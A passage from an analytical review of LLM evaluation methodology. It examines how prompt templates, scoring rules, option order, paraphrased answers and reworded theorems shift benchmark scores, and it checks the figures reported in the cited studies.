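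| SimpleQA | None | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Log-likelihood scoring probably does badly here because the software compares the options' probabilities at the start of the answer, before the model would name one. If a template asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", the most probable first word is "I", and all the options are improbable at that point. Their ranking may have little to do with the option the model would eventually name.

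The MATH results support the view that the quality of the marking rule matters more than whether a language model applies it. The conventional rule for MATH recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. However, the MATH templates also varied less than the others. They mostly switch between labels such as "Problem", "Task", "Answer" and "Solution", and some differ only in their solved examples. MATH scores might therefore have been stable under a cruder rule too.

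Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to check whether newer models were simply less sensitive. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2, so the marking method had affected scores in that generation too. Unlike this model, the original LLaMA-2 models in the 2023 study were not trained for conversation and often failed to write a usable answer, so a judge would have had fewer answers to mark.

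### Checking the figures

Two of the paper's figures need correcting. The text says that Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 0.17 under the judge, but that cannot be true if the standard deviation was 0.005. For 12 scores with a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when one score lies at each end and the other ten lie exactly in the middle. With a range of 0.17 it is then

0.17 / √(2 × 12) ≈ 0.035

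which is seven times the reported value. Conversely, a standard deviation of 0.005 allows a range of at most about 0.025. The range is probably the error, perhaps a slip for 0.017, because the paper gives almost the same standard deviation when GPT-4o mini acts as the judge. For NarrativeQA, the text puts the rank correlation under the conventional rule at 0.40, while the paper's own table has 0.59. The judge's 0.87 is higher than either.

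The judge's apparent quality also depends on which models are ranked. On GPQA Diamond, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open ones, the only ones for which the judge can be compared with log-likelihood scoring. Adding models that are much better or worse than the rest raises a rank correlation, because rewording rarely changes the order of models whose scores are far apart. The judge therefore made the rankings of similar models on GPQA Diamond more stable, but they were still not reliable.

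A judge could also produce stable scores by being too lenient. To rule this out, three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The choice of judge still mattered in one case. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of its score across templates was 2 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini marked them. Judges are themselves sensitive to wording, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators have to measure this sensitivity.

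### Stable averages and changing answers

According to the human markers, a model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the questions. The result depended on the template for the other 27%. For Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond, this share was 48%.

Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. This is defensible because agreement across all 12 templates is a strict requirement. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the model's usual result on that question, all 12 results would agree on only 73% of questions (0.974¹² ≈ 0.73). For GPQA Diamond, the chance is about 5%. The changes are probably concentrated on questions that are difficult for the model, where a user who words the question differently is much more likely to get a different result. Some changes may also be due to chance, even with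 greedy decoding, and the paper does not compare the templates with reruns of a single template.

These changes largely cancel out in the average. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and that on 140 of them each new template is like a fresh coin toss, while the results on the other 860 never change. The standard deviation of the number of correct answers is then

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.9

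or 0.6 percentage points. Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge look much like this, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and changes on 14% of the questions that the students checked. Even if 500 of the 1,000 questions were coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 1.1 points. A stable average therefore shows that no template helps or hurts on many questions at once. In the terms of generalizability theory, the variance for model × template is small, but the residual may be large.

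In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term prompt multiplicity for this pattern, in which different prompts give similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it by ambiguity and self-consistency. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which the model picks different options under at least two of the tested prompts. Self-consistency, calculated for each question, is the probability that the model picks the same option under two randomly chosen prompts. If a model picks Mercury under nine prompts out of ten and Venus under the tenth, the question counts towards ambiguity, but its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They set the threshold for a consistent answer at 0.8.

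Two models with nearly the same score can differ greatly on these measures. On Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 34.6%, each with a standard deviation across prompts of at most half a point. But ambiguity was 61% for the Llama-2 model and 31% for the Llama-3 model. Ganesh and colleagues argue that inconsistent and consistent errors do different harm. An answer that changes with the prompt may confuse users, but they can discover the problem by rephrasing the question. They need an outside source to discover a consistent error, because it looks like knowledge.

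The 61% is not comparable with the 27% from the human markers. The Med-HALT prompts differed in the order of the options rather than their wording, and the researchers used a form of log-likelihood scoring, which may exaggerate the changes. Ambiguity also counts a switch from one wrong option to another, which doesn't change the mark.

Averages can hide changes in whole subjects as well as in single questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) reports that models' overall MMLU scores varied relatively little between templates, while for most models the average spread within a single subject was around 10 points. Someone choosing a model for legal questions would care more about the variation in its law scores than about its stable overall score.

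### Results that point the other way

Other researchers have found considerable sensitivity without relying on log-likelihoods or exact matches. For *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected 250 million responses from small open models to 7,800 multiple-choice questions. Each question had 6,552 versions, which combined 13 instruction wordings with different option labels, separators and option orders, with or without solved examples. Their software marked each response by finding the option closest to it in meaning. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99%.

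That range overstates the effect of wording. One of the option orders in *DOVE* puts the correct answer first in every question, so a model that tends to pick the first option could score close to 100% with that order and far lower with others. A better comparison is the effect of instruction wording averaged over all the other choices, which was 8 points for Mistral-7B. That is still much larger than the effect measured with the judge for models of similar size on ARC-Challenge. The marking rule may account for part of the difference, because similarity of meaning is a poor guide when a response is little more than an option label.

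*ReliableEval* (2025) also reports substantial sensitivity in five larger models that were leading at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The template results from *Flaw or Artifact?* may not apply to other kinds of rewording, because its templates never changed the wording of the benchmark questions.

### Finding where a shift arises

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stored Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems and marked them with three rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.4%, looking for a number after a particular marker gave 87.9%, and looking for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.6%. The answers were identical each time, so the entire 36-point difference between the highest and lowest scores came from the marking.

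Such large differences are unusual, but they still occur with recent models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, though the median effect was 1.3 points. A few models' scores barely reflected their answers.

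*Flaw or Artifact?* isolates the effect of the marking rule only on NarrativeQA and MATH, where it applied both rules to the models' written answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, log-likelihood scoring used the models' probabilities instead of their written answers, so switching to the judge changed both the model's task and the marking rule. A third condition, in which a fixed rule extracts the chosen option from the written answers given to the judge, would separate the two effects. If that rule gave scores as stable as the judge's, the instability would have come from using probabilities instead of written answers. If the scores were still unstable, answer extraction would also be a cause.

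Unlike a faulty extraction rule, log-likelihood scoring correctly reports what it measures, the model's probabilities, which really do change with the template. Calling the result an artifact assumes that the benchmark is meant to measure the model's ability to give a correct answer when asked, which is what readers want to know for most benchmarks. Whether to reject an answer in the wrong format also depends on what is being measured. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test whether models follow formatting instructions, so rejecting a correct answer for its layout was an error. The same answer would be a real failure for a company whose software can read only one format.

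Gemma 2's results changed with the template on almost half of the GPQA Diamond questions, and marking errors do not explain this, since human markers had checked the answers. Some templates may have left the model more room to reason before it answered. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* would count such templates as different tests, because it requires prompt variants to keep the level of reasoning constant. Alternatively, the model may have been close to guessing, so that any small change could alter its answer. Repeating a single template several times, and comparing templates that allow the same amount of reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations.

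## The wording and order of multiple-choice options

A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the order, labels and wording of its answer options, as well as the template around them. Which of these matters most depends on how the software scores the model. If it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, a preference for one letter can decide the answer. If it compares the probabilities of the answer texts, an unusual phrase can make the right answer improbable.

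### Order and labels

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. To test whether models favoured the letter or the position, they removed the letters and had the models choose between the answer texts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters instead left it at 5.1. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were the main cause, although some models still favoured certain positions.

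Shuffling the options also changed how models ranked. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth among 11 models. They report an agreement of 0.564 between the rankings before and after shuffling, and describe it as Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1. However, the accuracies in their table give 0.564 as the ordinary tau, which runs from −1 to 1, so the rankings agreed better than the description implies. In other experiments, changing the labels or the scoring method moved some models by up to eight places.

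*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates two effects that earlier measures combined. The study tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and rotated the options so that every answer text appeared once at each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model picks different answer texts in different rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. Multiplying the two gives a common measure of bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers, because a question with a stable answer adds equally to every letter. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 and one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20 both get a bias score of 0.02.

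A correction for bias can make accuracy depend less on which letter holds the correct answer without lowering the flip rate. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 16.7 points depending on that letter. Dividing out the model's general preference for each letter, a method from Zheng and colleagues, cut this to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Asking each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities, cut it to 8.2 points and also lowered the flip rate. This second method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but much of the added stability came from consistent errors, as the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

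More accurate models flip less often. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95 in Ok and colleagues' experiments, and results from commercial models fit the pattern. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured flip rates on MMLU of 20% for GPT-4.1 mini and 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before the shuffling and 98.7% after it, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong.

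When the options were reordered, two small models in Ku's study switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of the questions, while their scores moved by less than a point. Chance probably explains many of these changes, because in five runs with the order unchanged, the same models gave the same answer every time on only 45% and 35% of questions. But chance does not explain every case, since in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, shuffling the options changed Grok 4's score on one small benchmark more than rerunning the benchmark did.

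### Competition between synonyms

An evaluator can avoid option letters by using a prompt template that omits the options, as one of the two ARC templates does, and scoring the text of each answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that the model then does not need to understand the multiple-choice format, as it would to choose a letter. But a model that has not seen the options spreads its probability over every way of answering.

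Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is not one of the options. In another example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

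Holtzman and colleagues proposed the correction mentioned earlier, which adjusts an option's score for how probable the option is without the question. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenbookQA from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Correcting for how common a phrase is can evidently also remove useful information.

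*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition between synonyms can change a model's answer only if the total probability of strings outside the list of options exceeds the gap between the top two options. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and all strings outside the list share 0.1. Even if that 0.1 consisted entirely of synonyms for the second option, its total would be only 0.4. The paper also defines the prediction without competition as the group of equivalent answers with the highest total probability.

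### Training on the same documents

These studies show that wording affects scores, but they can't show how large the resulting error is, because the models' actual knowledge is unknown. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to hold knowledge constant by training their own models. They used the language model GPT-OSS to translate a large collection of English text into Spanish, then trained a set of models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters on each version. They trained another model with 1 billion parameters on text translated from English into Spanish and back, so its training text differs from that of its English counterpart in wording but not in language.

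Most comparisons between languages use models trained on different documents, so a lower Spanish score may mean only that the Spanish documents contained fewer of the tested facts. Janeiro and colleagues removed such differences step by step. With ordinary Spanish training text, their smallest Spanish model scored 14.3 points below the English one on ARC-Easy. Splitting Spanish text into tokens as efficiently as English reduced the gap to 11.8 points, and using translations of the same documents reduced it to 5.9. These figures come from log-likelihoods divided by the number of characters.

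Training two models on the same documents in different languages gives them only approximately the same knowledge. Three model judges rated 500 of the translations on a scale from 1 to 5, with average scores of 4.5 for meaning, 4.3 for fluency and 4.4 for completeness. The translations contained some overly literal technical terms and missing text, which could matter for science questions. Because Spanish translations tend to be longer than their English originals and both models trained on the same number of tokens, the Spanish model may have trained on somewhat fewer documents. Two models can also learn different amounts from the same facts if one language expresses them in ways that are harder to learn.

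### The gap on ARC-Easy

The table gives the ARC-Easy scores of the smallest English and Spanish models. Janeiro and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding the scores.

| Scoring method | Prompt | English | Spanish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | English labels, no solved examples | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Log-likelihood per character | Same | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
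| Log-likelihood per token | Same | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| Log-likelihood minus that of the answer alone | Same | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Free generation, exact match | Model's own language, five solved examples | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |
| Log-likelihood | Model's own language, five solved examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |

Janeiro and colleagues take the equal results in free generation as a sign that the two models know about the same amount. But the first and fifth rows differ in their prompts as well as their scoring. In the first four rows, the Spanish model answered Spanish questions surrounded by the English labels "Question" and "Answer". When log-likelihood scoring uses the same kind of prompt as free generation, the gap is only 1.8 points. About two thirds of the original 5.3 points therefore came from the prompt rather than the wording of the answers, a template effect like those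 in the previous section.

The equal scores in free generation are also weak evidence by themselves. Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which could hide a small difference in knowledge, and both models scored less than half of what they scored with log-likelihoods. On TriviaQA, another free-generation benchmark, the smallest English model led by 6.1 points. The lead fell to 4.4 points when Janeiro and colleagues improved the prompts and accepted more wordings of the answers.

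### Paraphrasing the right and wrong answers

Janeiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write five alternative wordings for every option, with instructions to vary the length and vocabulary. Replacing only the correct answer with its most probable wording raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, and by about 14 points for the two larger ones on ARC-Challenge. When they paraphrased only the wrong answers (distractors), accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points.

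The experiment cannot establish their conclusion that many errors under standard scoring are mismatches of phrasing and that the models had the knowledge all along. Adding wordings of one option would make it win more often even if every wording received an independent random score. In that case, the correct answer would win a quarter of the time with one wording per option. With six wordings of the correct answer and one of each of the three distractors, it would win six times out of nine, or 67%. On MMLU, paraphrasing only the correct answer raised the smallest English model's score from 33.3% to 62.5%. Most of that increase probably comes from the extra chances to win.

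The method they recommend, ParaEval, avoids this by giving every option the same treatment. For a question q and an option a with a set of wordings W(a), which includes the original, the option's score is

s(a) = max log P(w | q), over all wordings w in W(a)

and the model's answer is the option with the highest score. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities for the question "Why does ice float on water?", showing the correct option and one distractor.

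| Wording | Correct option | Log-probability | Distractor | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The solid form has a lower density | −14.0 | It is colder | −8.0 |
| Short | It is less dense | −6.5 | Low temperature | −9.5 |
| Long | A given volume of ice weighs less than the same volume of water | −18.5 | The ice has a lower temperature than the water around it | −15.5 |
| Maximum | | −6.5 | | −8.0 |
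| Average | | −13.0 | | −11.0 |

With the original wordings, the model chooses the distractor because −8.0 is higher than −14.0. ParaEval instead compares −6.5 with −8.0, which changes the answer to the correct one.

Paraphrasing the options corrected some answers and spoiled others. In a question about ecological relationships, the smallest English model scored "mutualism" at −3.6 and the correct "parasite-host" at −4.2, but the paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5. In another question, the model correctly scored "They slow down" above "They speed up". When the wordings became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the wrong option scored higher, −8.1 against −8.2. Across ARC-Easy, ParaEval corrected 102 of this model's answers and spoiled 149. For the Spanish model, it corrected 126 and spoiled 124. The method therefore closed the gap between the two models on this benchmark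 mainly by lowering the English score.

ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish to about half a point or less across four benchmarks and all three model sizes. The largest gaps had been on MMLU, where they fell from 2.7–3.8 points to 0.4–0.5. Dividing by length left a larger gap on ARC-Easy, where ParaEval only reduced it from 4.3 points to 2.5.

### Maximum or average

In the last row of the invented example, an average would have kept the wrong answer, so the choice of rule matters. Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum because they want to know whether a model knows a fact in at least one form, not in every form. They are testing for an intrinsic capability, as defined earlier.

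An average of log-probabilities is a poor measure even of whether a model gets a fact right in every wording. One long or awkward paraphrase can lower the average a lot, even if the model would still assign it a higher probability than an equally long distractor. In the experiments, averaging left gaps of 4.1 to 6.0 points on the ARC benchmarks, which were larger than the gaps under standard scoring. This may be only because the Spanish paraphrases included more wordings to which the model assigned a low probability.

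Adding the probabilities of all the wordings would be the most direct remedy for competition between synonyms, and it matches the definition from Wiegreffe and colleagues. On the ARC benchmarks, adding them left gaps of 0.6 to 1.4 points, while taking the maximum left gaps of 0.3 to 0.5. The two rules usually give similar results because one wording tends to be far more probable than the rest. In the example, "It is less dense" is about 1,800 times as probable as the original wording, so adding the original hardly changes the total.

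Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because a single bad paraphrase can decide a question. Two annotators from the research team checked 20 paraphrases in each language, and both rejected one of the English ones. If one paraphrase in 20 is faulty, a question with four options and five paraphrases of each will contain one faulty wording on average. Some paraphrases also make the question easier. One correct answer in ARC-Easy describes dragging the edge of a mineral across a tile, and its highest-scoring paraphrase is "Streak test". A model could associate that name with identifying minerals without knowing what the test involves.

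### Larger models

Janeiro and colleagues also applied ParaEval to four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows by how many percentage points each model's English score exceeded its Spanish score.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, standard | ARC-Challenge, ParaEval | MMLU, standard | MMLU, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.2 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
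| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.4 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 4.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Every gap shrank, including those on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, but most remained. Using more paraphrases narrowed the gaps further. With wordings from Claude, GPT and Gemini combined, Qwen's gap on ARC-Challenge fell to 1.9 points. So the wording of answers also affects large models' scores when evaluators use this scoring method.

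No one knows how much of the remaining gap is error. These models were not trained on equal amounts of equivalent English and Spanish text, so they may well know more in English. If they do, a method that removed the whole gap could be less accurate than one that left part of it.

### Whether a smaller gap validates the method

The argument for ParaEval assumes that models trained on the same documents have the same knowledge. If so, any gap between their scores is an error, and a method that closes it is better. The argument avoids circularity because the assumption rests on how Janeiro and colleagues trained the models, and because the method could have failed to close the gap, as averaging did. It would become circular if the closed gap were then used as evidence that the models had equal knowledge. Using the size of the gap to choose between the maximum, the sum and the average has a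 similar problem, because if the Spanish models know slightly less, the rule that brings the gap closest to zero hides a real difference.

ParaEval reduced the gap between languages while preserving the expected gap between small and large models, which is some evidence that it does not work by shrinking every difference between models. The largest English model beat the smallest on ARC-Challenge by 15.8 points under standard scoring and by 16.9 under ParaEval. On MMLU, the difference was 7.7 points under both.

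The comparison between models trained on original and back-translated English provides further support, since it involves no change of language. Under standard scoring, the model trained on back-translated text was 2.3 points behind on ARC-Easy, and ParaEval reduced the gap to 0.1. On HellaSwag, however, the same model went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. One possible reason is that different language models wrote its training text and the paraphrases, so ParaEval may have replaced wordings that favoured the original English model with wordings that favoured the other model.

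Janeiro and colleagues checked for such effects by repeating the experiments with paraphrases from GPT and Gemini, and reported the same trend. The trend holds for ARC and MMLU but hardly for HellaSwag, where Gemini's paraphrases left the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models at 0.8 points and reduced the gap between the largest only from 1.6 to 1.5. Paraphrases written by people would test the explanation more directly, because all three paraphrasers were language models.

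A more decisive experiment would include a known difference in knowledge. Researchers could delete certain facts from the Spanish training text, retrain the models, and ask about both the deleted and the remaining facts. A sound method should close the gap between the models on facts that both had read and preserve it on facts that only the English model had read.

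## Logically equivalent statements of the same theorem

A test of sensitivity to wording assumes that the reformulated question means the same as the original. For most questions, someone has to judge this by reading both versions. Mathematics offers a stricter standard, because a computer can sometimes prove that two statements are logically equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, can check every step of a proof of both implications.

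Logical equivalence is too loose a standard to identify paraphrases. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains proofs of both. Each statement has a proof that doesn't use the other, so each trivially implies the other. The opposite extreme is to accept only statements that become identical when Lean computes and unfolds definitions. Under that rule, 1 + 1 = 2 counts as the same statement as 2 = 2, but swapping x and y in x + y = z produces a different statement.

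*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes an earlier method that checks whether the proof of one statement uses the other, but a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Li and colleagues instead require a chain of small permitted steps in each direction, such as rearranging the logic or substituting one side of a library equation for the other. When they asked a language model only for proofs that Lean would accept, it proved both implications for about two fifths of 104 pairs that did not make the same claim. Their rule accepted none of these pairs, but it certified only 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. *ITPEval* (2026) notes that failing this kind of check does not show that two statements differ.

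All these checks compare one Lean statement with another, but the questions in most benchmarks are in English. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes measuring how well an English theorem matches a Lean one as an unsolved challenge.

### Verified theorems, unverified paraphrases

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) combines the two. It takes 103 theorems from Mathlib, gives each a standard English wording, called its canonical form, and adds 657 paraphrases of eight kinds, written by GPT-4o. Nine models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to each. The table gives the average failure rate of four of the models on the first 50 theorems.

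| Kind of paraphrase | Example of the change | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Register | The claim moves to other mathematical vocabulary | 7.3% |
| Syntax | A synonym replaces a word | 5.3% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
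| Quantifier | "every number" becomes "for any number n" | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |

Lean had verified the 103 theorems but none of the 657 paraphrases. Thomas and Thomas checked some paraphrases with computer algebra, relied on fixed templates for others, and had an expert read every paraphrase that changed the definition or register. They also wrote 18 Lean proofs, which cover only representative examples.

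A Lean proof does not guarantee that the original English statement is true. In Lean, the square root of a negative number is 0 by convention, so √x ≥ 0 holds for every real x. In ordinary usage, √x is not a real number when x is negative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted two versions of this theorem but rejected it when it was phrased as "0 is less than or equal to √x". Its answers were inconsistent, but FALSE was a defensible answer to all three versions.

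### Finding faulty paraphrases by majority

Thomas and Thomas look for faulty paraphrases by comparing models. They flag a paraphrase if at least six of the nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, fail it after answering the canonical form correctly. They reason that other models often won't share one model's weakness, while a paraphrase with the wrong answer key will affect most of them.

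The connective paraphrases were the least reliable. Of the 15 that two annotators examined, 7 (47%) were wrong, and the audit flagged all 7. One theorem is that a number dividing both m and n also divides m + n. GPT-4o paraphrased this as a number dividing a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The benchmark marked models wrong for correctly answering FALSE. Removing the seven faulty paraphrases halved the failure rate for connective paraphrases, to about 11%.

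The same audit changed the ranking on MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes school word problems reworded by GPT-4 Turbo. Thomas and Thomas ran four models on 129 groups, each containing an original problem and its paraphrase, and flagged four. The table shows how many groups each model answered consistently and correctly, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged groups |
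|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o dropped from second to fourth because it had answered three of the four flagged groups correctly, while the other models had failed all four. Thomas and Thomas conclude that faulty paraphrases had inflated its score. However, the rule removes only groups that at least three of the four models fail, so a model loses a correct answer only when all the others fail that group. GPT-4o would have lost the same three groups if the paraphrases had been valid and it alone had answered them correctly. The models were also only one group apart originally, so a few removals were enough to reorder them.

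The paper describes the fault in two of the four groups. In group 25, the original problem gives a daily time of 0.5 hours and the paraphrase gives 30 minutes. All four models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100 instead of 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. But 30 minutes is half an hour, so the paraphrase was valid and exposed a weakness that all four models shared, unless the rewording also changed the unit of the rate. In group 27, three models gave the length of a throw, 1,200 feet, instead of how far it exceeded a range, 200 feet. That paraphrase may really have obscured the question.

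The audit can therefore discard valid paraphrases, and how often it does so depends on how similar the models are. If nine models each had an independent 15% chance of failing a valid paraphrase, six or more would fail it only about once in 1,600 cases, compared with 15% of the time if they always failed together. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that language models' errors are significantly correlated. The audit flagged no correct restatement in ten sets of statements they wrote themselves, but this is weak evidence about paraphrases that are hard for most models.

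The audit also misses errors. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups and found four other faulty paraphrases, which the audit had passed because the models still gave the expected answers. One of them, read literally, puts a person's weight at 998 instead of 498. The models may have guessed what the question was supposed to ask. Evaluators would do better to read flagged paraphrases than to delete them unread, and to read a sample of the unflagged ones too.

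### Consistency and compounded accuracy

Thomas and Thomas measured how often each model answered every wording of a theorem correctly. On the first 50 theorems, DeepSeek V3 did so for 82% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 50%, a gap of 32 points. Their accuracy on individual questions was 96.4% and 86.0%, a gap of about 10 points.

Most of that increase is arithmetic. If a model has the same independent probability of answering each of six wordings correctly, its chance of getting all six right is that probability to the sixth power:

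0.964⁶ ≈ 0.80 and 0.860⁶ ≈ 0.40

Two models that made their errors at random would differ by about 40 points. Thomas and Thomas confirmed this by shuffling each model's marks among all the questions 10,000 times. The spread across the models was 40.3 points in the shuffled data and 32.0 points in the observed data.

On average, the real models were fully consistent on about 9 points more of the theorems than the shuffled data predicted. Their errors clustered on certain theorems, which left more of the others free of errors. One would expect this clustering if some theorems are harder than others. Raw consistency therefore mostly reflects accuracy, and the remainder is not necessarily an effect of wording.

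### The conditional inconsistency rate

Thomas and Thomas define a model's conditional inconsistency rate as the share of theorems it gets wrong in at least one paraphrase, among those it answers correctly in canonical form. Paraphrases flagged by the audit do not count. On the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in canonical form, the rate was 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (18 theorems) and 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 (2 theorems).

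Chance explains little of Haiku's rate. Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers per question at temperature 0.7 and counted a failure as systematic if at most two of the eight were correct. Haiku failed systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew in canonical form and DeepSeek V3 on 4.0%. Most of the other models were between 8% and 18%, too close to rank with so few theorems.

On 84 shared theorems from the full set of 103, Haiku's inconsistency rate was 41.7% and DeepSeek V3's was 9.5%, so the ratio between them fell from nine to about four with more data. The paper calls the larger set independent, but it contains the first 50 theorems. If the 84 include the earlier 43, Haiku was inconsistent on 17 of the 41 new theorems and DeepSeek V3 on 6.

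The objection about compounding still applies. Thomas and Thomas argue otherwise because every theorem in the calculation is one the model gets right, but this condition removes only theorems that a model fails in canonical form. One failure in about six paraphrases still makes a theorem inconsistent. On the 43 theorems, the models' accuracy on individual questions ranged from 87% to 97%, and this 10-point range again became a 37-point gap in inconsistency rates. Adding more paraphrases would raise every model's rate even if the models stayed the same, so rates from benchmarks with different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable.

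A correct answer to the canonical statement is also weak evidence of knowledge, since all the theorems are true and a model that always answered TRUE would get every one right. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version of each of the first 50 theorems. Haiku's inconsistency rate was 39.6% on true statements and 14.6% on false ones. Thomas and Thomas take this to mean that rewording more often leads the model to reject theorems it knows than to accept falsehoods. But undetected faults in the paraphrases would produce the same gap. A careless rewording can easily make a true statement false but rarely makes a false one true, and a model that read the faulty paraphrase strictly would be counted as inconsistent.

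Most of the models tested had no built-in reasoning mode and could write at most 20 tokens, so their rates describe immediate answers. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, still had an inconsistency rate of 18.4%.

### Two formalisations of the same exercises

A benchmark that asks for Lean proofs avoids the ambiguity of English. The mathematician Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many standard concepts, such as the natural numbers and limits, from scratch. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restated 150 of its exercises with Mathlib's definitions. They gave specialised theorem provers, language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 128 attempts at each version.

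The provers solved an average of 63.5% of the exercises in the Mathlib version and 37.6% in Tao's. The "roughly 26%" drop that Taylor and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points, and the provers solved about two fifths fewer exercises in Tao's version. The three general-purpose models in the study all had smaller drops. With eight attempts per exercise, GPT-5.1 fell from 64.7% to 52.0%, Gemini 3 Pro from 60.7% to 46.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 70.0% to 47.3%.

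Almost all of the provers' drop came from exercises that rely on Tao's own definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none, they solved 67.1% in Tao's version and 68.1% in Mathlib's. On the 34 that needed ten or more, they solved 6.4% in Tao's version and 53.4% in Mathlib's.

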